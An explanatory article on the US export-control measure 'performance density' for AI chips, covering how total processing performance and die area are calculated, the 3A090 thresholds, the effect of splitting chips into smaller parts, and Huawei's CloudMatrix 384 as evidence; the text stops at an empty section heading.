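# Performance density: the export-control measure that divides an AI chip's performance by its die area

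## The 2022 chip rule and the gap left by smaller chips

Performance density is a measure in United States export rules for artificial intelligence (AI) chips. It divides a chip's total processing performance, a score for how much arithmetic the chip can do per second, by the area of the advanced logic silicon inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, added the measure in October 2023. Its first rule on AI chips, a year earlier, had set limits only on individual chips, so a buyer could in principle get around them by ordering a larger number of weaker chips. BIS has amended the rules several times since, most recently with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns data centres that sell computing power to companies from China and other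 arms-embargoed countries. Density is still one of the measures BIS uses to determine whether a chip needs an export licence.

### Dies, packages and transistors

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, each carrying one copy. A die is fragile and its contacts are tiny, so the manufacturer mounts it in a package, the housing that connects it to a circuit board. People use the word "chip" for both the bare die and the finished package. The distinction matters when a rule measures area, because one package can hold several dies.

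Some of those dies may be chiplets, which are designed to work together in one package as a single chip. Designers build this way because the machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, which caps the size of any one die, and because a defect ruins less silicon when the dies are small. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the American company whose products dominate the AI market, enlarged its dies until they approached the printing limit and then, with its Blackwell generation of 2024, moved to packages with more than one die. AI chips also commonly carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly.

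A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named after a length in nanometres, such as "7 nm", which no longer corresponds to any particular dimension on the die, but newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate turns the current through a channel on and off. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon with the gate on top. This design worked less well as transistors shrank, because current leaked through the channel even when the switch was off. In a non-planar transistor, the channel rises above the surface so that the gate can wrap around it, on three sides in FinFET designs and on all sides in newer gate-all-around designs. Factories use non-planar transistors at roughly 16 nm and below, and the density calculation counts only silicon with such transistors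 as area.

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first designed for drawing images but also suits any task that can be split into many small, identical calculations. The basic step in matrix arithmetic is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Nvidia's first specialised matrix circuits, introduced in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, which takes 64 such steps, in each cycle of the chip's clock. Speed depends heavily on how many bits, or binary digits, each number has. Circuits for 16-bit numbers are smaller and faster than circuits for 32-bit numbers, and the numbers take up half the memory, so a count of operations per second is hard to interpret without the bit length.

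### Entry 3A090 and the October 2022 test

The US Commerce Control List assigns alphanumeric codes to goods that may need an export licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created code 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The code's licence requirement at first applied mainly to China, with a presumption that BIS would refuse most applications. BIS justified the rule by arguing that China's armed forces were using advanced computing to plan operations and to improve calculations in the design of weapons, including nuclear ones, and that the Chinese state was using AI to surveil its population.

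Defining the controlled goods by measured performance means that nobody has to know what the buyer intends. This matters because a chip that trains a shopping recommender can also run a weapons simulation. BIS complained that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian industry to the armed forces, made it harder to tell which items were meant for which use. A performance limit also applies to products that nobody has designed yet, and to every type of chip. The 2022 entry listed graphics processors, neural processors, reprogrammable chips and custom-built chips together.

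The test had two halves, and a chip fell under the entry only if it met both:

- the bit length of an operation, multiplied by the number of such operations the chip could do per second in trillions, came to 4800 or more; and
- the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions over all its connections.

In BIS's worked example for the first half, a chip reached 4800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers (8 × 600) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handled several bit lengths, the highest product counted. The rule used the best figures the manufacturer claimed in its manual or brochure. The second half excluded traffic to ordinary working memory.

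Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip from 2020, was almost exactly at both limits. An appendix to *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) lists its speed as 312 trillion operations per second, which multiplied by 16 bits gives 4992, and its bandwidth over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, as 600 GB/s. The rule didn't count the chip's connection to its own memory, which ran at 2039 GB/s. The newer H100 exceeded both limits by a wide margin.

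The rule's bandwidth threshold matters because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time. Engineers split the work across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly swap partial results, so a fast chip on a slow connection spends much of its time waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that each H100 in an eight-GPU Nvidia server has 18 NVLink connections totalling 900 GB/s, while consumer GPUs in a machine without NVLink use a general-purpose connection at 32 GB/s. A high bandwidth figure was therefore a fair sign that a chip was meant for a data centre rather than a gaming computer. *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which read the rule as an attempt to confine the controls to chips meant for networking together in large facilities.

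### The A800 and the H800

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached the thresholds for both computing performance and chip-to-chip bandwidth, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by lowering either one. Nvidia lowered the bandwidth, which was the smaller sacrifice. By early November 2022, Chinese computer sellers were advertising a chip called the A800, and Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) compared its specifications with those of the A100. Chip-to-chip bandwidth had dropped from 600 GB/s to 400, but computing performance was unchanged at 4992, above the threshold of 4800. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second assurance mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the forbidden bandwidth, so a software lock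 that the customer could undo would have failed the test.

By March 2023, Nvidia had followed with the H800, a version of the H100. Nvidia said the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger cut in NVLink bandwidth this time, from 900 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, but that format matters mostly in scientific simulation and very little in AI, so for training a model the H800 was an H100 with slower connections between chips.

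Analysts disagreed about how much the slower connections mattered. One consulted by Reuters called the A800 a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, judged performance in real AI applications to be nearly identical to that of the originals, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. The best single piece of evidence came later and somewhat supports the second view. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which Zhao and colleagues describe as state of the art, on 2,048 H800s. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly changed how it divided training among the chips to make up for the lost bandwidth. So the restriction did make training harder, but good engineers could largely compensate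 in software.

### Many chips below the limit

The A800 and H800 fell outside the 2022 rule because their bandwidth was below its limit. The rule's computing threshold left a separate gap, which removing the bandwidth limit would not have closed.

A hypothetical chip with half the A100's performance would score 2496. Under the 2022 rule, its maker could sell it to China freely, with connections of any speed, because the entry did not cover chips below 4800. Two thousand of these chips could do the arithmetic of a thousand A100s, with none of the throttling that Nvidia had to apply to the A800. The rule applied the 4800 limit to each chip and set no limit on their combined performance. In answer to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) confirmed that 3A090 measures the performance of a single chip, whereas an older entry for computers adds up performance across several.

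Doubling the number of chips means buying more packages and circuit boards, and the network has to carry traffic that would otherwise have stayed inside one die. Anyone training a large model already deals with such demands, because the machine they use has thousands of parts. Patel and colleagues thought that a designer could easily build an AI supercomputer from chips that each stayed under the threshold, provided that the connections between them were fast. They were describing a possible design, whereas the A800 was already on sale, so the case for closing the second gap rested more on anticipating a workaround than on a product known to use it.

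Lowering the performance limit alone to cover the smaller chips would also have covered products the government did not want to control, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A limit of 1600, low enough to catch the weaker data-centre chips, would also have caught discontinued data-centre products and consumer gaming cards. An old chip and a new one can have the same modest score, but the old one needs a larger piece of silicon to reach it. CSET thinks officials likely divided performance by area to tell the two apart, using density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is.

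### What BIS changed in October 2023

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. The agency had concluded that chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It replaced the old paragraph of 3A090 with two new ones. One covers chips that need a licence, and the other covers less powerful chips that exporters may in some cases ship after notifying the government. Neither paragraph contains a bandwidth test, so a data-centre chip that reaches 4800 now needs a licence however slow its connections are. This change brought the A800 and the H800 under the controls. BIS also renamed the score total processing performance and defined it more tightly, because companies had complained that the 2022 text was unclear about what counted as an "operation".

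(One passage of the same document muddies this. Asked to explain how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. The control paragraphs themselves have no such parameter, and both CSET and the law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* (2023), treat it as gone. The reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.)

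For chips scoring below 4800, BIS added performance density. BIS said the measure was meant to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together be as powerful as the restricted ones. The idea is that cutting a modern die in half halves both its performance and its area, so the ratio stays the same and each half can remain controlled at a score well below the old limit.

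The density parameter does this without any count of how many chips a customer buys. It restricts the sale of small chips with high performance for their die area, but a customer who can obtain permitted chips may still connect as many of them as money and electricity allow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the 2022 and 2023 controls assume someone can stop restricted buyers from aggregating lower-performance chips, but provide no means of doing so. The density parameter can make aggregation less attractive by leaving buyers with chips that are either very weak or need a large die area for their performance.

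## How performance density is calculated and which values trigger control

An exporter classifies a data-centre chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, and its performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies. The exporter compares both figures with a set of thresholds. The definitions and thresholds below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction that reprinted entry 3A090 in full.

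### Total processing performance

BIS defines the score with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a unit can perform each second. The 2 is in the formula because chip makers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition in each step as separate operations. A data sheet that advertises 300 trillion operations per second therefore describes a chip with 150 MacTOPS. In practice an exporter can ignore MacTOPS and multiply the advertised figure by the bit length. (Doubling the advertised figure again is an easy mistake to make, and would give Nvidia's A100 a score of 9984 instead of 4992.)

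Nvidia's V100, the 2017 data-centre chip that introduced the company's specialised matrix circuits, is a good example because its score follows from a few published numbers. Nvidia's specifications list 640 of these circuits, called Tensor Cores, with a top clock speed of 1.53 billion cycles per second. Each core performs 64 multiply-accumulate steps per cycle on 16-bit numbers. The calculation goes as follows:

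- 640 × 64 × 1.53 billion is about 62.7 trillion steps per second, or 62.7 MacTOPS.
- Doubling that gives about 125 trillion operations per second, which is the figure Nvidia advertises.
- Multiplying 125 by 16 bits gives a TPP of 2000.

A single step can involve numbers of different bit lengths. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how the V100's Tensor Cores multiply 16-bit numbers but can add the products to a 32-bit total, which loses less precision over a long sum. BIS counts only the inputs to the multiplication, so the V100's bit length is 16. If the two inputs differ in length, BIS uses the longer one, so a circuit that multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit number also has a bit length of 16.

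As under the 2022 rule, if a chip handles several number formats, the exporter must use the highest product. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. Multiplying each speed, in trillions, by the bit length gives 1248, 4992 and 4992, so the A100's TPP is 4992. The last two products are equal because the chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long. Multiplying by bit length is meant to keep a chip from getting a higher score merely because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. Because the highest product counts, a maker also can't lower the score by quoting the speed for a format the chip handles badly.

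Data sheets often list a second, larger set of figures for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros. Since 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip some of the zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. On the A100, this doubles the advertised speed on 16-bit numbers to 624 trillion operations per second. BIS instead uses the speed for dense matrices, where the chip has to do all the multiplications. Using the A100's larger figure would wrongly give a TPP of 9984, the same result as doubling twice.

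TPP is a theoretical peak based on the manufacturer's published claims, and calculating it doesn't require a test program. It is easy to check from public documents, but two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in how fast they train a model. CSET notes that companies often reduce a chip's performance while testing and packaging it, so a bare die may have a higher TPP than the product the customer receives.

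### Dividing by the die area

The second formula is shorter:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. The A100 and the V100 each have one such die, and the memory stacks beside it don't count. Nvidia gives the areas as 826 mm² for the A100 and 815 mm² for the V100, so the densities are:

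- A100: 4992 ÷ 826 = 6.04
- V100: 2000 ÷ 815 = 2.45

The V100 and A100 dies are almost the same size, but the A100 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per square millimetre. It came out three years later, and TSMC of Taiwan made it on a 7 nm process instead of the V100's 12 nm. Nvidia had also redesigned the Tensor Cores to do more operations per cycle. Performance density reflects both the new process and the new design, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

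(Entry 3A090 also contains a measure called "memory bandwidth density", which applies to high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. It divides the memory's data rate by the area of its package or stack, and has no role in classifying a logic chip.)

### The thresholds

BIS sorts data-centre chips into two controlled classes. Paragraph 3A090.a is the stricter one, called the licence tier here, and 3A090.b is the notification tier. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the conditions in either of that tier's rows.

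| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence tier (3A090.a.1) | 4800 or more | any |
| Licence tier (3A090.a.2) | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification tier (3A090.b.1) | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notification tier (3A090.b.2) | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Density matters only for data-centre chips with a TPP between 1600 and 4800. Chips above that range need a licence whatever their die area, and 3A090 doesn't cover chips below it.

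The two notification rows overlap. For TPP from 2400 to 4800, the first row already covers every density in the second, so the second row adds only the chips between 1600 and 2400. Because the second row has no upper limit on TPP, read literally it also includes some chips above 4800 that are in the licence tier. CSET resolves the conflict by applying the stricter paragraph and treats every data-centre chip at 4800 or above as needing a regular licence.

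The tiers differed greatly in practice when BIS created them. Under the 2023 system, according to CSET, BIS would deny most applications to send licence-tier chips to China or another arms-embargoed country. Exporters had to apply at least 25 days before shipping notification-tier chips to those countries, and CSET could not say what standard BIS would use to review the applications. Shipping notification-tier chips elsewhere required no licence under these rules.

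The A100's TPP exceeds 4800 and its density exceeds 5.92, and either is enough to put it in the licence tier. Those limits are 4 percent and 2 percent below the A100's values, respectively, which suggests that officials used this chip as their reference point for both. The V100 is in neither tier. Its TPP of 2000 is above the floor of 1600, but a chip at that level is controlled only if its density is at least 3.2, and the V100's is 2.45.

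The V100 also illustrates CSET's point that a TPP limit of 1600 alone would have covered older products. A chip made with the A100's technology, at a density of 6.04, would need a die of only about 331 mm² to match the V100's TPP of 2000. A limit on TPP alone would treat the two chips the same, but the density test puts the new chip in the licence tier and leaves the V100 uncontrolled.

Officials also wanted to exclude consumer gaming chips from the controls. Performance density does not help with this, because a gaming chip can be as modern and as dense as a data-centre chip. BIS instead exempted gaming chips separately, based on the market a chip is for.

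### How much silicon a chip needs to avoid control

Because density is TPP divided by area, each density limit implies a minimum area. A chip's density is below 3.2 only if its area is greater than its TPP divided by 3.2. The same calculation with 5.92 gives the area needed to stay out of the licence tier.

A data-centre chip with a TPP from 1600 to just below 2400 must have a performance density below 3.2 to avoid both tiers. Its die area must therefore be more than 500 mm² at the bottom of that TPP range, rising to about 750 mm² at the top. For a TPP from 2400 to just below 4800, performance density must be below 1.6, which requires more than 1500 mm² at the bottom of the range and about 3000 mm² at the top.

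| TPP | Area needed to avoid the licence tier | Area needed to avoid both tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | more than 270 mm² | more than 500 mm² |
| 2000 | more than 338 mm² | more than 625 mm² |
| just below 2400 | more than 405 mm² | more than 750 mm² |
| 2400 | more than 405 mm² | more than 1500 mm² |
| 3600 | more than 608 mm² | more than 2250 mm² |
| just below 4800 | more than 811 mm² | more than 3000 mm² |

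The required area doubles at a TPP of 2400, which matters because printing limits die size. Standard machines can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², at once. The A100 and the V100 both nearly fill that area.

A single die can therefore meet the requirement for any TPP below 2400, since 750 mm² fits within one exposure. At 2400 or above, the required area is at least 1500 mm², which is too large for a single die of ordinary construction. An uncontrolled data-centre chip in that range needs at least two large dies in its package, and close to 4800 it needs four.

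Designers may find it more useful to start from the area and ask how much performance they can offer without entering either tier:

- With up to 500 mm², the TPP must stay below 1600.
- Between 500 and 750 mm², it must stay below 3.2 times the area.
- Between 750 and 1500 mm², it must stay below 2400.
- Between 1500 and 3000 mm², it must stay below 1.6 times the area.
- Above 3000 mm², it must stay below 4800.

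Between 750 and 1500 mm², adding silicon doesn't raise the permitted performance. Above 1500 mm² it does, but only slowly. Two dies of the maximum size total 1716 mm², which allows a TPP of about 2745. That is only 14 percent more than a single die can offer, for twice the silicon. The manufacturer also has to pay for a larger package and for the connections between the dies, so under the rule such a chip is legal to sell but expensive for its performance.

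The notification tier is much easier to reach. A single die of at least 811 mm² can have a TPP just below 4800 and a density under 5.92. If Nvidia lowered the A100's TPP from 4992 to 4799 without changing the die, the chip's density would fall to 5.81, and it would move from the licence tier to the notification tier. To leave both tiers with the same die, Nvidia would have to cut the TPP by more than half, to below 2400.

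These figures hold only if the die area is fixed and honestly measured. Every square millimetre of non-planar silicon also counts equally, though one made at 16 nm costs less and holds far fewer transistors than one made at 3 nm.

### Chips not meant for data centres

In a note to the entry, BIS exempts a chip from the density thresholds if its TPP is below 4800 and it isn't designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming chip with a TPP of 3000 and a die of 300 mm² has a density of 10, above the threshold of 5.92, but 3A090.a and 3A090.b don't cover it. The same chip would be in the licence tier if the company marketed it for data centres.

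A gaming chip with a TPP of 4800 or above loses the exemption, but it is still eligible for the exception that BIS created for less sensitive exports. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card powerful enough to pass the limit. Under the 2023 rules, sending one to China required the expedited procedure, while sending one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam required no licence. The rules for gaming chips depend only on TPP, regardless of performance density.

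According to CSET, BIS and companies' lawyers will judge whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres by considering whether the designer built in features specific to data centres, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and whether it promotes the chip for data centres in press releases or data sheets. Either kind of evidence can be enough. Chip-to-chip bandwidth, which BIS removed from the formal test in 2023, therefore still has some influence as a sign of what a chip is for, but no numerical limit applies to it.

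This part of the classification is less exact than the rest. Two people with the same data sheet will calculate the same TPP, but they may disagree about whether a workstation card with a fast connector is a data-centre product. The test depends on how the chip was designed and marketed, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server room. CSET describes the exemption as a way to avoid controlling chips that "could not be easily used in datacenters" to train large AI systems. The slow connections between consumer cards support that reasoning for large training runs, but they matter less when each card can work on its own, for example when it runs a model small enough to fit in its memory. For such work, a buyer can order any number of modern gaming chips with a TPP just under 4800, so the exemption leaves open much of the gap that the density measure was meant to close.

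### The entry after 19 November 2026

The February 2025 text predates BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips going to China and Macau. That rule didn't change which chips are controlled, and it didn't amend the part of the regulations that contains 3A090.

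The rule of 19 November 2026 amended that part. Apart from the controls on data centres that sell computing power, the main changes BIS lists are a licence requirement for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), stricter presumptions for chip factories and packaging companies, and the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. None of these changes alters the density calculation or its thresholds.

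*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the same main changes and no revision of the thresholds. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the new limit for data centres, which BIS expressed as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s. The use of TPP for this limit indicates that it remains the agency's basic unit for measuring computing power.

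The density formula and the thresholds of 1.6, 3.2 and 5.92 therefore appear to be unchanged. This is based on summaries of the amendments, so a company classifying a product should check the amended entry itself.

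## What splitting a chip does to total performance and to density

Dividing a chip into equal parts lowers the TPP of each part but leaves its performance density unchanged.

Splitting a chip means designing a smaller one with fewer copies of the same circuits, on the same manufacturing process. AI accelerators suit this well because much of the die is one block repeated many times, like the 640 Tensor Cores of the V100. A chip with half as many blocks does about half the arithmetic on about half the silicon.

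### Why density stays the same

Take a chip with a TPP of T and a die area of A, so that its density is T ÷ A. Cut it into n equal parts:

- Each part has a TPP of T ÷ n.
- Each part has an area of A ÷ n.
- Each part has a density of (T ÷ n) ÷ (A ÷ n), which is T ÷ A again, because the n cancels.

A chip with a TPP of 4000 on 400 mm² has a density of 10. If it is split into two equal halves, each has a TPP of 2000 on 200 mm², and its density is still 10.

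The derivation assumes that the arithmetic circuits are spread evenly over the die. If they aren't, some parts are denser than others. Suppose one half of the example chip has a TPP of 3000 and the other 1000, each on 200 mm², giving densities of 15 and 5. The weaker half is not controlled because its TPP is below 1600, but the stronger half has most of the performance and is denser than the original chip. The original density is the average of the parts' densities, weighted by area, so at least one part is always at least as dense as the whole.

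The derivation also assumes that splitting adds no area, but each part needs its own connections to memory, to the host computer and to the other parts. If these take up e extra square millimetres per part, the density falls to T ÷ (A + n × e), and it falls further with every additional cut. Ordinary connections take up too little space to bring the example chip's density below the thresholds. Each half would need to grow from 200 to more than 338 mm² to leave the licence tier, and to more than 625 mm² to leave both tiers. On the other hand, splitting may raise both TPP and density slightly, because a smaller chip is easier to cool and its maker may be able to run it at a higher clock speed.

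### Cutting up an H100

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. Its die measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4, more than three times the licence-tier threshold of 5.92. If an H100 were split into equal parts and their maker sold them for data centres, the parts would be classified as follows.

| Number of parts | TPP of each | Area of each | Density | Result |
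|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Licence tier, because of TPP alone |
| 3 | 5277 | 271 mm² | 19.4 | Licence tier, because of TPP alone |
| 4 | 3958 | 204 mm² | 19.4 | Licence tier, because of density |
| 9 | 1759 | 90 mm² | 19.4 | Licence tier, because of density |
| 10 | 1583 | 81 mm² | 19.4 | Not controlled |

Splitting the chip into four parts brings each below the TPP limit of 4800, so a rule that tested only TPP would leave them all free to export. The density test keeps them in the licence tier, as it does when the chip is split into five to nine parts. With ten parts, each has a TPP below 1600, where BIS doesn't test density, so 3A090 no longer covers them even though their density is unchanged.

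A buyer can still get under the limits by splitting an H100, but the density test raises the number of parts needed from four to ten. For any data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more, the rule works like a single TPP limit of 1600, a third of the headline limit.

Some real products fell into this range as soon as BIS published the thresholds. In 2023, Patel and colleagues were surprised that the controls covered Nvidia's small L4 data-centre chip, since its performance was well below the level that even advocates of strict controls wanted to restrict. They attributed its inclusion to its density.

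A buyer of older, less advanced chips can avoid control with fewer splits, because at densities between 1.6 and 3.2 control starts at a TPP of 2400. A hypothetical package with two V100 dies would have a TPP of 4000 and a density of 2.45, which puts it in the notification tier. If the maker sold the two dies in separate packages, each would have a TPP of 2000 at the same density, and neither would be in a tier.

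In explaining the notification tier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the weaker chips in that tier could train large AI systems if used "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". The same reasoning applies to chips just under the 1600 floor, though a buyer would need more chips and more money. Below that floor, BIS does not count on performance limits to prevent such training.

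### One die of a newer flagship

Nvidia's B300, a flagship of the Blackwell generation, has two large processor dies in one package. *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* (Tom's Hardware, August 2025) relayed a Reuters report that the company was working on a version with one die and half the memory. This would be a real case of splitting, with n = 2.

In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Progress, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) estimated the B30A's TPP at about 30,000 from its reported specifications. That is almost twice the H100's and more than six times the limit of 4800, so the B30A would be in the licence tier whatever its density. Its density would also be high, because a single die with a TPP of 30,000 has a density of about 35 even at the printing limit of 858 mm².

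Density would start to matter only if Nvidia cut the B30A into seven or more parts, each with a TPP of about 4286 or less. To get each part's TPP below 1600, Nvidia would have to cut the B30A into 19 parts, each no larger than about 45 mm², or the full B300 into 38.

The number of parts needed to escape control has therefore risen with each generation, from four for the A100 to ten for the H100 and 38 for the B300. BIS hasn't tightened the floor, but the flagships have become faster, so a chip just under 1600 now has a much smaller fraction of a flagship's performance. That makes the rule stricter relative to the best hardware, although a buyer who wants only as much computing power as a thousand A100s still needs the same number of permitted chips as in 2023.

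Splitting a chip can make it eligible for case-by-case review under the newer policy for exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened this review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Neither limit depends on die area, so a maker can meet both by splitting a larger chip. The reported B30A, with a TPP of 30,000, is over the first limit. A third of a B300 would have a TPP of about 20,000 and could qualify, even though its density would be as high as the full chip's. Such a chip would still need a licence.

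### What finer splitting costs

The B30A is also useful for estimating costs, because Adamson and colleagues worked out what a buyer would pay for a training cluster of B30As with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth as a cluster of B300s. The buyer needs twice as many chips. Their estimate has three parts:

- Server hardware costs 1.1 times as much. They put an eight-chip B30A server at about $293,000 and a B300 server at about $530,000, so two of the smaller servers cost slightly more than one of the larger.
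- Networking between servers costs twice as much, on the assumption that its cost grows in proportion to the number of chips.
- Energy costs 0.8 times as much.

Servers make up about 71 percent of the cost of a typical cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent. Weighting the three figures by these shares gives a total cost 1.24 times that of the B300 cluster. A government or a large company can afford a surcharge of about a quarter, and Adamson and colleagues note that state subsidies could easily cover it.

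The energy figure is the weakest of the three. It comes from the H20, an earlier chip that Nvidia weakened for China, whose servers use well under half the power of servers with the full version. The H20 lost far more than half of its arithmetic performance, so it may be a poor guide to a chip that loses exactly half. But the energy figure hardly affects the result. If energy cost the same for both clusters, the total would be 1.26.

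Ten parts would be considerably more expensive than two. If networking again grew in proportion to the number of chips and the other costs stayed the same, a cluster of tenth-size chips would cost about 2.7 times as much as the original, and networking would account for most of the bill. This is only a rough extrapolation. Smaller chips can probably manage with slower and cheaper links, which would lower the figure, while the additional packages and circuit boards would raise it. (A maker could also mount several of the parts on one board, which raises the separate question of whether BIS would add them up.)

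Memory is harder to divide than logic. A tenth of the 80 GB on the H800, a version of the H100, is 8 GB, but high-bandwidth memory comes in whole stacks. Those on Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, hold 16 GB each. A maker of tenth-size chips must therefore buy more memory in total than the original chip had, or use a slower and cheaper kind.

Splitting a chip also complicates the software, because engineers must divide a model among more chips. Some ways of dividing a model need little communication between chips, but others, such as splitting each matrix calculation across several chips, need frequent exchanges with very short delays. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, explain that many operators keep such exchanges within a single server because the network between servers is too slow. With smaller chips, a server holds less computing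 power, so operators reach the limit of a single server sooner.

More parts also mean more breakdowns. In *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, 陶 (2026) writes that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day. Ten times as many chips wouldn't necessarily fail ten times as often, since each would be simpler, but the operator would have many more connections to maintain.

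### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The best evidence that many weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones comes from the Chinese company Huawei. US controls keep it from buying Nvidia's best chips and using the most advanced factories. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its own Ascend 910C chips to work almost like one machine. Nvidia's closest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) compares the two.

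| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 780 trillion | 2500 trillion |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second, whole system | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per trillion operations per second | 1.87 W | 0.81 W |

Each Huawei chip has less than a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so it is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's. It uses 3.9 times as much power, or 4.1 times according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They consider this a minor problem in China, which has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced silicon.

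The network takes up a large part of the machine. Four of the 16 racks contain only switches, the devices that route data between chips. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, describe seven switch chips in each of the 48 servers and another 112 in the switch racks, for a total of 448 switch chips to 384 AI chips. The system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, because copper cables can't carry data fast enough over the distance between racks. In return, the network is nearly as fast between servers as within them, with a bandwidth loss of less than 3 percent and less than a microsecond of extra delay, according to Zuo and colleagues.

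Huawei's engineers also tested the system on DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model. It produced more text per unit of peak computing power than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. This is impressive, but the test favours Huawei's design. DeepSeek-R1 consists partly of hundreds of sub-networks called experts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text, so it divides easily among many chips. The engineers placed one expert on each die and wrote specialised software for the exchanges between them. The test also covered only running a finished model, and training puts different demands on the network.

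The CloudMatrix is limited evidence about splitting for two reasons. First, its high power use is partly due to Huawei's older manufacturing process, so it probably overstates how much energy a buyer would waste by splitting a modern chip. Second, the Ascend 910C is itself a powerful chip, with a TPP of about 12,500, well above the limit of 4800 and not far below the H100's. Matching the CloudMatrix's total performance with tenth-size H100s would take about 3,030 chips instead of 384, and a correspondingly larger network. Huawei has shown that it is practical to split a given amount of performance among about three times as many chips, but nobody has yet shown the same for chips with a TPP below 1600.

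### Larger systems in 2026

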